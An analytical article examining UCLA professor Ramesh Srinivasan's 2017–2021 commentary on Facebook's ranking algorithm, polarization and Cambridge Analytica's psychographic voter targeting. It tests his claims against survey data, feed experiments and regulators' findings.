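# Ramesh Srinivasan on Facebook, misinformation, Cambridge Analytica and elections

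## Who Srinivasan is and what he was responding to

Ramesh Srinivasan is a professor of information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and a frequent commentator on technology companies and politics. In op-eds and interviews between 2017 and 2020, he argued that Facebook was damaging democratic elections in two ways. Its software chose what each user saw by rules users could not inspect, and its advertising business let campaigns use personal data to send different voters different messages. He at first asked the company to explain how it selected content, but by 2020 he wanted legislation and public audits.

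Srinivasan trained as an engineer. His UCLA faculty profile, *Ramesh Srinivasan*, lists a degree in industrial engineering from Stanford (1998), a master's from the MIT Media Laboratory (2002) and a Harvard doctorate in design studies (2005). Much of his research has been fieldwork far from Silicon Valley. The programme note for a Young Turks interview, *Trump's Takeover Of Social Media And How To Fight Back* (2017), mentions non-literate tribal communities in India, Native American communities, and bloggers who helped to overthrow the government of Kyrgyzstan. Since 2015 he has directed UCLA's Digital Cultures Lab, which studies how new technologies affect societies around the world. *Whose Global Village?* (2017) draws on his fieldwork to explore how communities might shape the systems they use. *Beyond the Valley* (2019) criticises the power of the large technology companies and describes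 alternatives that communities run themselves. During the 2020 presidential race he spoke publicly for Senator Bernie Sanders as a national surrogate, on technology policy according to Chris Ryan's website.

Srinivasan's fieldwork explains why his criticism of algorithms extended beyond elections. In a Quartz op-ed published shortly before his 2017 book, he described searching Google for "Cameroon" before a trip there. Wikipedia and the CIA's World Factbook came first, and he didn't find a site from Cameroon until page three. He also wrote about Zuni friends who guard sacred knowledge because they believe it can bring curses if it falls into the wrong hands, which conflicts with the Californian assumption that information should be free. In both cases he objected that a small group of engineers had built its own outlook into systems that nearly two billion people used. His election commentary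 applies the same objection to American party politics.

Srinivasan's role in the Sanders campaign affects how to read what he said in 2020. Speaking to CoinDesk that March, he used the campaign's "we" throughout and promised that a Sanders administration would push for "a digital privacy bill of rights". Five weeks earlier he had called for a digital bill of rights under his own name in The Guardian. Jacobin's *Democratize the Internet* (2019) had already presented him as sharing Sanders's view that the biggest technology firms must be confronted. Democracy Now! (2020), a daily news programme, interviewed him that May and October, but the presenter introduced him only by his university post and, in October, his latest book. Listeners were not told that he had worked that year to elect one of Donald Trump's rivals. His criticism of Facebook predates the campaign work by more than two years,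 so the campaign cannot be its source. But the campaign work is a reason to be careful with his claims about which party Facebook helped, such as his statement in October 2020 that online disinformation had skewed to the right.

### How Facebook's feed and advertising worked in 2016

In 2016, Facebook users first saw the news feed, a scrolling column of posts from friends and pages they followed, with paid posts mixed in. On most days there were more posts than anyone would read, so software called the ranking algorithm chose which posts each user saw and in what order. The journalist Annalee Newitz, in *It's time to get rid of the Facebook "news feed"*, a commentary written after the 2016 election, called it a mix of "secret-sauce algorithms", and Facebook did not publish the formula.

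Outsiders knew roughly how Facebook chose which posts to show a user. According to a column that the conservative blog Hot Air reposted (2017), the choice depended heavily on how often the user had recently interacted with the person posting and how many likes and comments the post had already drawn. The first factor is a form of personalization, which means selecting content for a user based on records of their past activity, and the second is popularity. Srinivasan drew the same distinction for a Los Angeles radio audience in LAist's *A handful of programmers in Silicon Valley are curating your internet experience*, where he said that personalized algorithms feed people information "based on our existing biases or existing digital appetites".

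Suppose a newspaper posts a dry summary of an immigration bill, and a cousin whose posts the user often likes writes an angry paragraph about the same bill that has drawn two hundred comments. If posts are ranked by the user's past likes and the number of comments, the cousin's post goes to the top. Neither input measures accuracy, so misinformation (false or misleading content, whether or not the person spreading it means to deceive) is ranked the same way as everything else.

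Engagement is the general term for the clicks, comments, shares and time spent that the company measures. Eli Pariser, who ran the liberal news site Upworthy, said in MPR News' *The reason your feed became an echo chamber* (2016) that most algorithms aim to increase it. The motive is commercial, since users who stay longer see more advertisements and leave more data behind. In *Transparency*, Ghonim and Rashbass (2018), two fellows at Harvard's Kennedy School, called optimizing for engagement "the structural problem of social media platforms".

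Facebook handled advertising separately. An advertiser wrote a post, described the people who should see it and bid for space in their feeds. The description could use information Facebook held, such as age, location and the pages a person had liked. The advertiser could also supply a list of names, such as a file of registered voters, which Facebook matched to accounts. Some of the information came from data brokers, which collect personal information from many sources and sell it. The advertisement looked much like an ordinary post. A campaign could run many versions at once, and some were dark posts, which appeared only in the chosen audience's feeds and not publicly on the advertiser's page.

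An ordinary post spreads because the ranking algorithm favours it, while an advertisement reaches a voter because somebody paid to target that voter. The two can reinforce each other, since people also share and comment on advertisements. But evidence that one changes minds is not evidence about the other, and Srinivasan often conflated them. In a March 2017 CNN op-ed, Srinivasan (2017) moves within a few paragraphs from advertisements built on brokers' data to the "invisible algorithms" that arrange the news.

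Facebook's reach made the subject seem urgent. In the same op-ed, Srinivasan reported that 44 percent of American adults got news through Facebook, which then had nearly 1.8 billion users worldwide. He also called it the place where Americans go first for news, but the 44 percent figure does not establish that, because someone who sees some headlines on Facebook may still get most of their news from television.

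### From the 2016 election to the 2020 campaign

The argument over Facebook began before Srinivasan is known to have joined it. Fortune (2016) reported two days after Trump's victory that critics considered the company among those most to blame, mainly for circulating fake news stories. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, answered that it was "a pretty crazy idea" to think fake news had influenced the vote. BuzzFeed News' *Mark Zuckerberg Can't Stop You From Reading This* contrasted his remark with the company's admission the following year that it had found Russian advertisements on its platform. Some scholars doubted the charge from the start. Helen Margetts (2016), in *Don't Shoot the Messenger!*, published by the Oxford Internet Institute a week after the election, asked whether social media had produced the "post-truth" politics that commentators blamed on it. Newitz, who was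 critical of the news feed, thought it impossible to prove that fake news had swayed voters more than the usual propaganda.

Srinivasan's own contributions start in early 2017, around the publication of *Whose Global Village?*. The most substantial is the CNN op-ed, which named Cambridge Analytica a full year before the firm became notorious. Cambridge Analytica was a data firm that had the Trump adviser Steve Bannon on its board. Srinivasan's evidence for its reach was then largely the firm's own boasts. He quoted its chief executive's claim to have profiled the personality of every American adult. He also included the firm's denial that it had discouraged anyone from voting.

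In March 2018 newspapers disclosed that Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Zuckerberg testified before the Senate and then the House that April, and opened with an apology. The New York Review of Books judged that the toughest questions came from House Republicans convinced that Facebook censored conservatives, a complaint that returned in 2020.

In November 2018, The New York Times published an investigation of Facebook based on interviews with more than fifty people. According to a summary by Rising Up With Sonali, an interview programme on which Srinivasan appeared several times, Zuckerberg and his deputy Sheryl Sandberg had ignored warning signs and then tried to hide them. The company had also hired a Republican opposition-research firm, which tried to discredit activist critics by linking them to the financier George Soros. In the spring of 2019, Zuckerberg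 publicly changed course and asked Congress for regulation in four areas, including election integrity. This was shortly after a gunman in Christchurch, New Zealand, livestreamed a massacre on Facebook, and in the same week that the US housing department sued the company for letting advertisers target demographic groups in ways that broke fair-housing law.

During the 2020 campaign, the dispute shifted to what platforms should remove or label. In May, Twitter attached fact-checking labels to two of Trump's tweets about postal voting, and Trump responded with an executive order aimed at Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from liability for what their users post. Democracy Now!'s *Trump Executive Order Threatens to Punish Social Media Companies over Fact-Checking* (2020) reported that Zuckerberg defended Facebook's refusal to police misinformation, including false political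 advertisements, on the same day. Srinivasan told Democracy Now! the next morning that the order would probably fail in court and was a distraction. He was more worried about the money, potentially hundreds of millions of dollars, that he expected Trump's campaign to spend online, especially on Facebook, to "behaviorally microtarget people". Microtargeting means sending different political messages to small groups or individuals chosen by their data. He did not mention that Democrats bought the same service. The New Republic later reported that Joe Biden's campaign spent nearly as much on Facebook advertising as Trump's did.

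Six days before the vote, Republican senators questioned the heads of Facebook, Google and Twitter about alleged censorship of conservatives. The next day, Srinivasan said on Democracy Now! that no evidence supported the allegation and that it might serve as a pretext for declaring the election invalid. Trump later disputed his defeat, but mainly by alleging fraud in the voting and the count.

| When | Event | Srinivasan's commentary | Written record of it |
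|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 | Trump wins the presidency | None located | None |
| February to April 2017 | Trump's first months in office | Op-eds for Quartz and CNN; interviews on MSNBC and The Young Turks | Full text of the op-eds; titles or programme notes for the interviews |
| October 2017 | False stories spread after the Las Vegas shooting | Rising Up With Sonali | Host's introduction |
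| February 2018 | Reaction to Facebook's new ranking rules | Rising Up With Sonali | Host's introduction |
| April 2018 | Zuckerberg testifies after the Cambridge Analytica disclosures | Rising Up With Sonali | Host's introduction |
| November 2018 | New York Times investigation | Rising Up With Sonali | Host's introduction |
| Spring 2019 | Zuckerberg calls for regulation | Rising Up With Sonali | Host's introduction |
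| January 2020 | Democratic primary campaign | Op-ed for The Guardian | Full text |
| May and June 2020 | Pandemic; Trump's order on Section 230 | Democracy Now!; CNN op-ed with Rene Bermudez | Transcript; full text |
| October 2020 | Senate hearing before the election | Democracy Now! | Transcript |

### Gaps in the record

The record of Srinivasan's commentary on Facebook and elections begins in 2017. He may well have spoken about the 2016 campaign during it, since his March 2017 interview on The Young Turks was his fifth appearance there, according to the programme note, which doesn't give the subjects of the other four. The LAist interview is undated, and his remark in it that he tends "not to be a Trump supporter" would fit either 2016 or 2017.

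The record of Srinivasan's views is weakest between the 2017 op-eds and the 2019 book, a period that includes the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The only written record of his five appearances on Rising Up With Sonali is the host's introductions, which are not evidence of what he thought. In April 2018, for example, the host spoke of Cambridge Analytica "helping Donald Trump win" as background to the hearing, but that strong causal claim was the host's. Titles may not reflect his views either. Redacted VIP's *The Facebook Algorithm Is Changing Life In A Bad Way*, an interview with the comedian Lee Camp from about the spring of 2017, has a title that sounds like a thesis, but nothing shows that Srinivasan chose it.

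Srinivasan is also less precise in live interviews than in print, so where the two differ, his op-eds are the better guide to his considered view. In October 2020, for example, he described Section 230 on Democracy Now! as a proposal that "regulates the extremist content", which is close to the reverse of what the law does.

The dates on Ramesh Srinivasan's website are often the dates on which somebody posted an item there. Its *Interviews & Appearances* list dates his Democracy Now! interview about Trump's executive order to 8 May 2020, three weeks before Trump signed the order. *UCLA Professor Srinivasan Talks to Democracy Now about Trump and Twitter* (2020), a notice from his university's LA Social Science, dates the interview to 29 May. The site also lists his CNN op-ed of 15 March, *Facebook is helping to power Trump* (2017), under 31 August, and The Guardian's piece of 28 January 2020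 under 9 May. The original publishers' dates are more reliable, and they show that he was writing about Cambridge Analytica a year before the scandal broke.

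## How Facebook's selection of content divides voters

Srinivasan's March 2017 CNN op-ed tried to explain why Donald Trump could keep making false claims without losing his supporters. He put much of the blame on Facebook. He argued that a large share of Americans got news there, much of it from friends who shared their politics. Facebook's software narrowed the selection further, and users could not see what it had left out. Getting news of Trump's first orders on immigration and oil pipelines this way intensified people's "euphoria or anger" and made the public more divided.

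Srinivasan ended his argument with corrections that failed. News organisations debunked Trump's claims that Barack Obama had wiretapped him and that fraud had cost him the popular vote, but "the administration" rejected their reports as partisan. Srinivasan did not say that Facebook users rejected the reports. The op-ed has no evidence that people with one-sided feeds were less willing to believe a correction, which he would have needed to connect the feed with Trump's resistance to fact-checking.

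### Popularity, personalization and the engineers' assumptions

Srinivasan told LAist that algorithms favour popularity as well as personal taste. His example of popularity was search engines, which give prominence to people whom others have often searched for or linked to. The op-ed's example is Facebook's list of trending topics. In January 2017, the company said it would start promoting vetted news stories there, not only articles that were popular within a social network.

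The division Srinivasan described depends mainly on personalization, which gives a liberal and a conservative different stories, or on popularity measured among friends who already agree. A list of the most popular stories in the country would not divide voters this way, because it would show everybody the same thing.

Srinivasan objected most to the secrecy. Someone who buys a conservative newspaper can see the liberal one beside it on the stand, but a Facebook user cannot see the posts that the ranking algorithm left out. He told LAist that users don't know what choices the software makes for them, and that a narrow selection reinforces some ideas while hiding others.

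In Quartz, he traced those choices to the outlook engineers build into their systems. He thought this went "far beyond filter bubbles", Eli Pariser's term for personalized selections that shut out unfamiliar views. Srinivasan's fear in Quartz that a few Californian engineers were making the world's cultures more alike is somewhat at odds with his argument in the CNN op-ed that their software was driving Americans apart.

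The two claims are compatible if the engineers exported personalization itself. Srinivasan came close to saying this in January 2020, when he told Roell in *The best books on Silicon Valley* that engineers learn to make systems fast and efficient and to "personalize" information, but learn little about the societies that will use them. His example was Myanmar, where he said Facebook had treated the military as a legitimate source and its Rohingya victims as terrorists. But ignorance of a country's politics is a separate problem from personalization, and more local knowledge would not stop a feed from showing American voters the kind of posts they already liked.

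### How many Americans relied on Facebook for news

Srinivasan correctly reported the figure of 44 percent, which comes from a Pew Research Center survey of 4,654 adults in early 2016. Pew found that 67 percent of adults used Facebook and that about two-thirds of those users got news there. The 44 percent includes people who saw news on the site only occasionally. Across all social media, 62 percent of adults got some news, but only 18 percent said they did so often.

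The economists Hunt Allcott and Matthew Gentzkow surveyed about 1,200 adults after the vote for *Social Media and Fake News in the 2016 Election* (2017). Only 14 percent named social media, across all platforms, as their most important source of election news, while about 57 percent named television. This contradicts Srinivasan's claim that Americans went to Facebook first. He also compared Facebook's audience with the readership of The New York Times and The Washington Post, although much of the news on Facebook consisted of links to newspapers like these.

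Srinivasan's argument can still hold with the corrected figure, because it does not require Facebook to be anyone's main source of news. A person who learns of an immigration order from television may still become angrier about it after reading friends' posts. But because the figure is smaller, Facebook can explain less of the national division.

### Sorting by friends and sorting by software

The op-ed mentions friends and algorithms separately, but when it says that Facebook "divides us", it doesn't address which of them contributes more to the division. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* distinguishes between them by describing three models of how a post spreads. In the subscription model, the post reaches people who chose to follow its author. In the network model, it travels further each time someone passes it on. In the algorithmic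 model, software shows it to people whose past engagement suggests they will be interested. Every platform mixes the three.

A user whose friends are all liberals would have a mostly liberal feed even if Facebook showed every post in chronological order, so changing the ranking algorithm would do little for her. She would need posts from outside her circle. If another user has friends in both parties but the software ranks the conservatives' posts too low for him to reach, changing the ranking could help him.

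Before the 2016 election, Facebook researchers measured how much friends' sharing and Facebook's ranking each reduced users' exposure to political news from the other side. In *Exposure to Ideologically Diverse News and Opinion on Facebook*, Bakshy, Messing and Adamic (2015) studied 10.1 million American users who listed their politics on their profiles. If these users had received political news links from random people, about 45 percent of liberals' links and 40 percent of conservatives' links would have come from the other side. Among the links their friends actually shared, the figures were 24 and 35 percent. Ranking then removed 8 percent of the remaining opposing links for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. Friends thus narrowed the selection more than the software did, especially for liberals. These findings call for some caution, because the researchers worked for Facebook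 and people who list their politics on a profile may not resemble other users.

Facebook also decides how much weight to give posts from friends. In June 2016, it changed its ranking to favour posts from friends and family over those from publishers. A researcher writing for Informed Comment (2019) found that Facebook traffic to seven large news organisations, including CNN, Fox News and The New York Times, then fell noticeably. The change therefore made a user's circle of friends matter more in the months before the election.

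*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2021) gives stronger evidence against Facebook's algorithm. In 2018, the economist Ro'ee Levy offered randomly chosen Facebook users subscriptions to either liberal or conservative news outlets. The algorithm showed participants fewer posts from outlets on the opposing side, even when they had subscribed to them, than from outlets on their own side. This is close to what Srinivasan claimed, because Facebook held back many posts that participants had asked for. Seeing news from the other side made participants slightly less hostile to the opposing party but did not change their opinions on political issues.

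Later data suggest that he put too much emphasis on friends. *Asymmetric Ideological Segregation in Exposure to Political News on Facebook* (González-Bailón et al., 2023) examined the political news available to 208 million American users around the 2020 election. Liberals and conservatives overlapped less in the news they saw than in the news their connections made available, and still less in the news they engaged with. News from pages and groups divided the audience more sharply than news from friends. People choose which pages to follow and which groups to join, but Facebook also recommends groups, so these data cannot fully separate users' choices from the company's.

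### When Srinivasan began to blame the business model

In his 2017 op-ed, Srinivasan wrote that Facebook magnified anger, but he did not say that the company profited from it. By 2016, other critics were already saying that Facebook ranked posts for engagement because attention brought in advertising money. In The Hindu's *How equal is the Internet?*, an interview about his 2017 book, Srinivasan said that companies collected data because it "makes a lot of money", which concerns the value of personal information and does not explain why one post would outrank another. Rising Up With Sonali did connect advertising with polarizing news that October, but in its own introduction to his interview.

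In his dated op-eds and interviews, Srinivasan first linked revenue with attention in the January 2020 conversation with Roell, when he said that Facebook and Google were "monetizing the lives and data of billions of people" and trying to hold their attention. He also argued that two people with similar backgrounds and politics could log in and find completely different worlds, which caused "massive amounts of polarization" across a whole society. *How has the internet splintered our democracy?*, an undated video promoting his 2019 book, may be older, but in it he said only that companies directed content to suit their corporate interests.

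On 29 May 2020, Srinivasan told Democracy Now! that algorithms were "optimized for our attention" and that conspiracy theories and sensational posts were good at holding it. Two weeks later, he and Rene Bermudez made the full argument in CNN's *How Silicon Valley is putting our rights at risk* (2020). They wrote that technology companies make money from people's behaviour, so their software gives the most visibility to sensational material, and the resulting feeds "stoke our greatest fears and anxieties".

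News reports may have influenced him. MediaWell, a digest of media research and news, lists a Verge headline from 26 May that year about Facebook reportedly ignoring its own research showing that its algorithms divided users. The Wall Street Journal had broken that story, quoting a 2018 internal presentation which warned that the algorithms exploited people's attraction to divisiveness. Srinivasan didn't cite the report in either piece, so this influence is only a guess based on the dates.

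#### Facebook's internal documents

Much better evidence came out in 2021, when the former Facebook product manager Frances Haugen leaked thousands of pages of company documents. Many of them concerned a 2018 change to the ranking algorithm. Monash Lens' *Facebook and the unconscionability of outrage algorithms* (2022) explains that Facebook worried people were scrolling past posts without responding, so it began to favour posts that drew comments. Under the scoring system, which the Wall Street Journal published, a like earned a post one point, while a substantial comment could earn it thirty. People often comment because they disagree, so a post that started an argument could outrank one that many people liked without commenting.

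Facebook had said the change would encourage friendly contact between friends and family. According to RealClearInvestigations' *Facebook Files, Pt. 3* (2021), a summary of the Journal's report, the documents show that the change rewarded outrage instead and that Zuckerberg resisted fixes that might harm the business. Zuckerberg replied that journalists were using selected documents to paint "a false picture" of the company. In an outside study, *Quantifying Echo Chambers and Their Impact on News Engagement* (2025), the economist Callum Shaw similarly found that a 2018 update strengthened connections between like-minded users, increased engagement with news that matched their views, and shifted engagement from reliable mainstream outlets to unreliable ones.

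This is good evidence for what Srinivasan wrote in 2020, but it cannot support his account of Trump's rise, because Facebook made the change more than a year after the 2016 election.

Srinivasan used stronger language after the leak. In Democracy Now!'s *The Facebook Papers*, broadcast in October 2021, he said that the algorithm "prioritizes divisive, polarizing and hateful content" because it puts people into "fight or flight". The documents support the narrower claim that the software gave priority to posts likely to get a response, and that divisive posts often got one. He was more careful with UCLA that autumn, when he said he did not think the companies intended to divide people but that they had learned that division held attention. The broadcast also failed to distinguish the software that orders posts in the feed from the software that suggests groups. The presenters described test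 accounts set up by Facebook staff, including one for a fictional Trump supporter that soon received invitations to groups promoting the QAnon conspiracy theory. Those invitations came from the software that suggests groups, so changing the order of posts in the feed would not have stopped them.

### What happened when researchers changed the feed

Internal documents can show what a company rewarded, but not whether that changed its users' politics. To find out, researchers have to alter the feeds of randomly chosen people and compare those people with everyone else. Facebook's owner, now called Meta, let academics do this during the 2020 election.

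In one of these studies, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra, Pan and colleagues switched a random group of users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The Facebook part had about 23,400 participants and ran for three months from late September. People with the chronological feed spent much less time on the site, so the algorithm was holding attention. They saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and the uncivil share of what they saw fell by almost half. These findings agree with Srinivasan. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69 percent, which suggests that the algorithm was keeping some misinformation out. After three months, the two groups did not differ significantly in how polarized they were, either on political issues or in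 their dislike of the other party.

Nyhan, Settle, Thorson and colleagues (2023) tested the filter bubble more directly in *Like-Minded Sources on Facebook Are Prevalent but Not Polarizing*. They found that about half of what the typical American user saw in the feed came from friends, pages and groups that shared the user's politics, and about 15 percent came from the opposite side. Only around 7 percent of what users saw was news. The researchers then cut posts from like-minded sources by about a third for three months for a random group within a sample of 23,377 people. This group saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably, including their dislike of the other party and their belief in false claims. The study could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, a small shift compared with the ordinary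 differences between people. Srinivasan was right that feeds were lopsided, but this result weakens his claim that lopsided feeds drive people apart.

In a third experiment, Guess and colleagues removed all reshared posts from some users' feeds for three months, eliminating the main way posts go viral. These users saw much less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and knew less about current events by the end. Their political attitudes did not change measurably.

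#### The dispute over the emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer, Lundquist and colleagues questioned what the chronological-feed experiment had measured in *Social Media Algorithms Can Curb Misinformation, but Do They?* (2024). Around election day in November 2020, Facebook had introduced emergency changes to its ranking to limit false stories about the vote, and it kept them in place until the following March. They calculated that the share of untrustworthy news in users' feeds fell by at least 24 percent after these changes. For more than half of the experiment, therefore, people in the comparison group had an algorithmic feed with less untrustworthy news than usual.

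This weakens the finding that ranking keeps misinformation out, since Facebook's everyday algorithm may have been worse at it. It also makes the result on attitudes harder to interpret, because if everyday ranking divides people more than the emergency version did, the experiment would have missed some of the effect. Bagchi and colleagues did not show that there was such an effect. Their criticism matters less for the study of like-minded sources, which reduced a particular kind of post and did not compare the algorithm with a feed without one.

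#### Experiments on X

Two later experiments on X, formerly Twitter, did find political effects. *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes one that did not need the company's permission. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 volunteers installed a browser extension that used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or contempt for democratic rules. For ten days, the extension moved such posts down the feed for some people and up for others. Participants then rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who saw fewer hostile posts became about 2 points warmer, and those who saw more became about 2.5 points colder. The latter group also reported more anger and sadness while using the site.

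This experiment is the best evidence for Srinivasan's argument about anger. Its results may differ from the Facebook results because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues reduced everything that like-minded sources posted, including holiday photographs, while Piccardi and colleagues singled out hostile political posts. A post's content may matter more than whether its author belongs to the reader's party. Still, 2 points out of 100 is a modest change, and the experiment tested hostile posts rather than X's own ranking.

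Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested the effects of X's ranking in *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*. For seven weeks in 2023, they randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several current questions. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasised, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. They did not change party or come to dislike the other side more. The algorithm changed political opinions without widening the gap between the parties, a different harm from the one Srinivasan described in 2017. X's algorithm also promoted conservative posts and demoted traditional news organisations, which Facebook's may not have done.

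Switching people from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after it was turned off. This may be one reason the Facebook experiment found so little effect. Its participants had used an algorithmic feed for years, and their friends, pages and habits stayed largely the same during three months without one.

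Even a longer study of individuals would miss some of what worried Srinivasan. When researchers change one person's feed, that person's friends, the newspapers and the politicians all keep responding to the usual algorithm. In the leaked documents, European political parties complained that the 2018 ranking change had pushed them towards more negative posts because positive ones no longer reached people. If parties and publishers everywhere became harsher in response to the algorithm, users with a chronological feed would read the harsher posts too. An experiment comparing them with other users would find no difference, even if the algorithm had made politics angrier for everyone.

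## Cambridge Analytica and the psychological targeting of voters

In his March 2017 op-ed, Srinivasan also blamed posts that campaigns paid for. He argued that Trump's side had combined Facebook data with data brokers' files, used this to estimate voters' personalities, and sent each voter the post most likely to sway that kind of person. He named Cambridge Analytica as the firm that boasted that it could do this.

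A psychographic profile is an estimate of a person's personality traits, inferred from data about them. Cambridge Analytica used the Big Five, a standard psychological model that scores people on openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Grassegger (2016), in a magazine article that Motherboard ran in English, described how the firm's chief executive, Alexander Nix, demonstrated the method at a New York conference that September. In his example, two advertisements both supported gun rights but used arguments suited to different personalities. The version for neurotic and conscientious voters showed a burglar's hand smashing a window. The version for voters who were agreeable and less open to new things showed a man and a child out shooting ducks.

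Nix contrasted this with the usual practice of targeting people by demographic group. He called it "a really ridiculous idea" to send all women or all African Americans the same message. But the best-documented targeting by the Trump campaign relied heavily on race and neighbourhood.

### The firm's claims about itself

Srinivasan quoted two company statements, Nix's claim to have profiled 220 million adults and the denial about discouraging voters, and both appear in Grassegger's article. He introduced the second as a denial that the firm had influenced the result. He left out the sentence just before it, "Psychographics was hardly used at all," so readers of the op-ed did not learn that the firm disputed his main claim.

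The omitted sentence is also weak evidence. In the same statement, the firm said it did not use data from Facebook, although Nix had told Grassegger that it did. The firm had a reason to exaggerate its methods when seeking clients and to play them down when journalists became alarmed. Srinivasan needed evidence from outside the company, but there was little in March 2017.

### How Facebook data reached the firm

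Much more came out in March 2018, when Christopher Wylie, the firm's former research director, told his story to The Guardian, The New York Times and Channel 4 News. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), later reconstructed what had happened from seized computers, emails and interviews. The ICO (2020) set out its findings in a letter to Parliament.

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at Cambridge University, built a Facebook app called thisisyourdigitallife, which included a personality quiz. About 300,000 people used it and let it read their Facebook data. At the time, Facebook also let such apps collect data about users' friends, unless the friends had restricted this in their privacy settings. Facebook estimated that the app had collected data on up to 87 million people.

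The quiz gave Kogan personality scores for the app's users, and Facebook gave him the pages they had liked. A model could use both to learn which likes tended to go with which traits, then estimate the personality of a user's friend who had never taken the quiz. For example, if users who liked certain bands and authors usually scored high on openness, the model would give a high openness score to a friend who liked the same ones.

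In June 2014, Kogan's new company, Global Science Research, signed a contract to sell the results to SCL Elections, the British company behind the Cambridge Analytica brand. The two companies matched Kogan's data to SCL's voter files by name, date of birth and location. A matched record could include a voter's name, address, likely party, voting frequency and predicted personality. The first deliveries in autumn 2014 covered 2.1 million voters, and the total eventually reached about 30 million.

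Facebook missed several chances to stop this. In April 2014 it reduced apps' access to friends' data. It then rejected Kogan's request to keep his access longer, but let his app continue collecting data during a grace period. After The Guardian reported on the arrangement in 2015, Facebook asked Kogan's company to delete the data. According to The Intercept's *Facebook Failed to Protect 30 Million Users From Having Their Data Harvested*, published in the same month as Srinivasan's op-ed, Facebook believed that Kogan and SCL had done so. SCL's staff deleted some of it in early 2016, but the ICO found that they were still deleting more in April 2017, including a database named "kogan_import", so the firm still held some of the data when the op-ed appeared.

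Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica on 16 March 2018. The next day it rejected the term "data breach" in a statement reproduced in *Cambridge Analytica* (Coppex, 2020). Kogan had not needed to break into anything, because Facebook's own system for apps gave him the friends' data. He broke Facebook's rules by using it commercially. Kogan told the BBC that he had no idea the Trump campaign would use his work and that Facebook and Cambridge Analytica were both trying to blame him (Kirka and Katz, 2018, *Academic says he's being scapegoated in Facebook data case*).

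People often confuse the figures in this story:

| Number of people | What it counts | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| About 300,000 | Users of Kogan's app worldwide | ICO |
| Up to 87 million | App users and their friends worldwide | Facebook's estimate |
| About 30 million | American voters whose data or predicted traits reached SCL | ICO |
| 220 million | American adults whose personality the firm had profiled | Nix's claim |

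#### What Srinivasan had right

Srinivasan was right that the firm combined Facebook data with data brokers' files, although its spokesperson had in effect denied it. The ICO found consumer and voter data in SCL's holdings that appeared to come from companies such as Acxiom, Experian and Infogroup. Srinivasan blamed the practice on lax American privacy laws. Those laws explain how the firm could buy the brokers' files, but Kogan's data came from an app that broke Facebook's terms.

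He did not mention the collection of friends' data or Kogan, although Grassegger's article had already named Kogan as SCL's source for the method. He could not have known of the 87 million estimate or the doubts inside the company, which came out later. There is no transcript of his April 2018 interview with Rising Up With Sonali to show whether he changed his account.

Nix's figure of 220 million was marketing, and Srinivasan repeated it without checking. A list of SCL's data from September 2015 included personality data on 30 million people. The firm extended some of its predictions, such as partisanship scores, to everyone in its database, so Nix may have had something similar in mind for personality. But the ICO thought the models were probably much less accurate for people whose data was not used to build them.

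The data collection violated people's privacy regardless of how well the profiles worked. Millions of people had their data taken because a friend had used an app, and most of them never knew. The ICO fined Facebook £500,000, and Britain's Insolvency Service had Nix disqualified from running companies for seven years. Silicon UK's *Cambridge Analytica Not Involved In Brexit Vote, Watchdog Concludes* reports that the US Federal Trade Commission approved a $5 billion fine for Facebook in July 2019.

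### The messages in Little Haiti

Srinivasan gave one example of psychological targeting in a campaign, from an October 2016 Bloomberg report. He wrote that the Trump campaign had aimed dark posts at African American voters in Miami's Little Haiti district. The posts referred to the Clinton Foundation's failures in Haiti and to Hillary Clinton's use of the word "superpredators" in 1996. He added that the campaign chose posts by psychological profile as well as by demographic group.

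Bloomberg's findings, as Fortune (2016) summarised them a few days before the election, do not support that last point. An unnamed campaign official spoke of "three major voter suppression operations" aimed at liberals, young women and Black voters. The campaign sent criticism of the Clinton Foundation to residents of Little Haiti and used Facebook to show Black voters the "superpredator" remark. Srinivasan merged these two efforts into one. Neither required a personality test, since a Haitian American might care about a charity's record in Haiti whatever her personality.

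A much fuller record appeared in autumn 2020, after Channel 4 News obtained the Trump campaign's 2016 voter database and shared it with reporters in Florida. According to the Miami Herald's *How the Trump campaign used big data to deter Miami-Dade's Black communities*, the campaign had sorted voters into eight groups, including one labelled "deterrence" for Clinton supporters who might lose the motivation to vote. This group included more than 28,000 people in Little Haiti, half of them Black. It also included about half of all Black voters in Miami-Dade County, almost twice the rate for everyone else.

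The reporters listed personality traits among the data behind these labels, but nobody outside the campaign knows how its model selected people. Srinivasan may therefore have been partly right about psychological profiles, although the pattern in the data is one of race and location.

The database also casts doubt on the firm's denial that it had discouraged voting. Matthew Oczkowski, who had worked at Cambridge Analytica and was the campaign's chief data scientist, described the deterrence group in 2017 as "folks that we hope don't show up to vote". Wylie had made a similar accusation in his 2018 *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary*. He said that the firm offered "voter disengagement" as a service and that, as he understood it, the targets were African Americans. But he had left in late 2014, before the 2016 campaign, and had not worked on those projects.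 A Trump spokesman told the Miami Herald that every advertisement was meant to win supporters, but he did not explain why the campaign had a deterrence category.

Trying to lower an opponent's turnout is an old tactic, and some of the messages merely criticised Clinton's record. Others were deceptive. A pro-Trump group working with Cambridge Analytica ran a clip of Michelle Obama saying that someone who can't run her own house can't run the White House. The group presented her remark as an attack on Clinton, although Obama had been talking about her own family. The clip also ran on Florida television. This deception is better evidence of an attempt to manipulate voters than anything known about personality scores.

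### Did the profiles help Trump?

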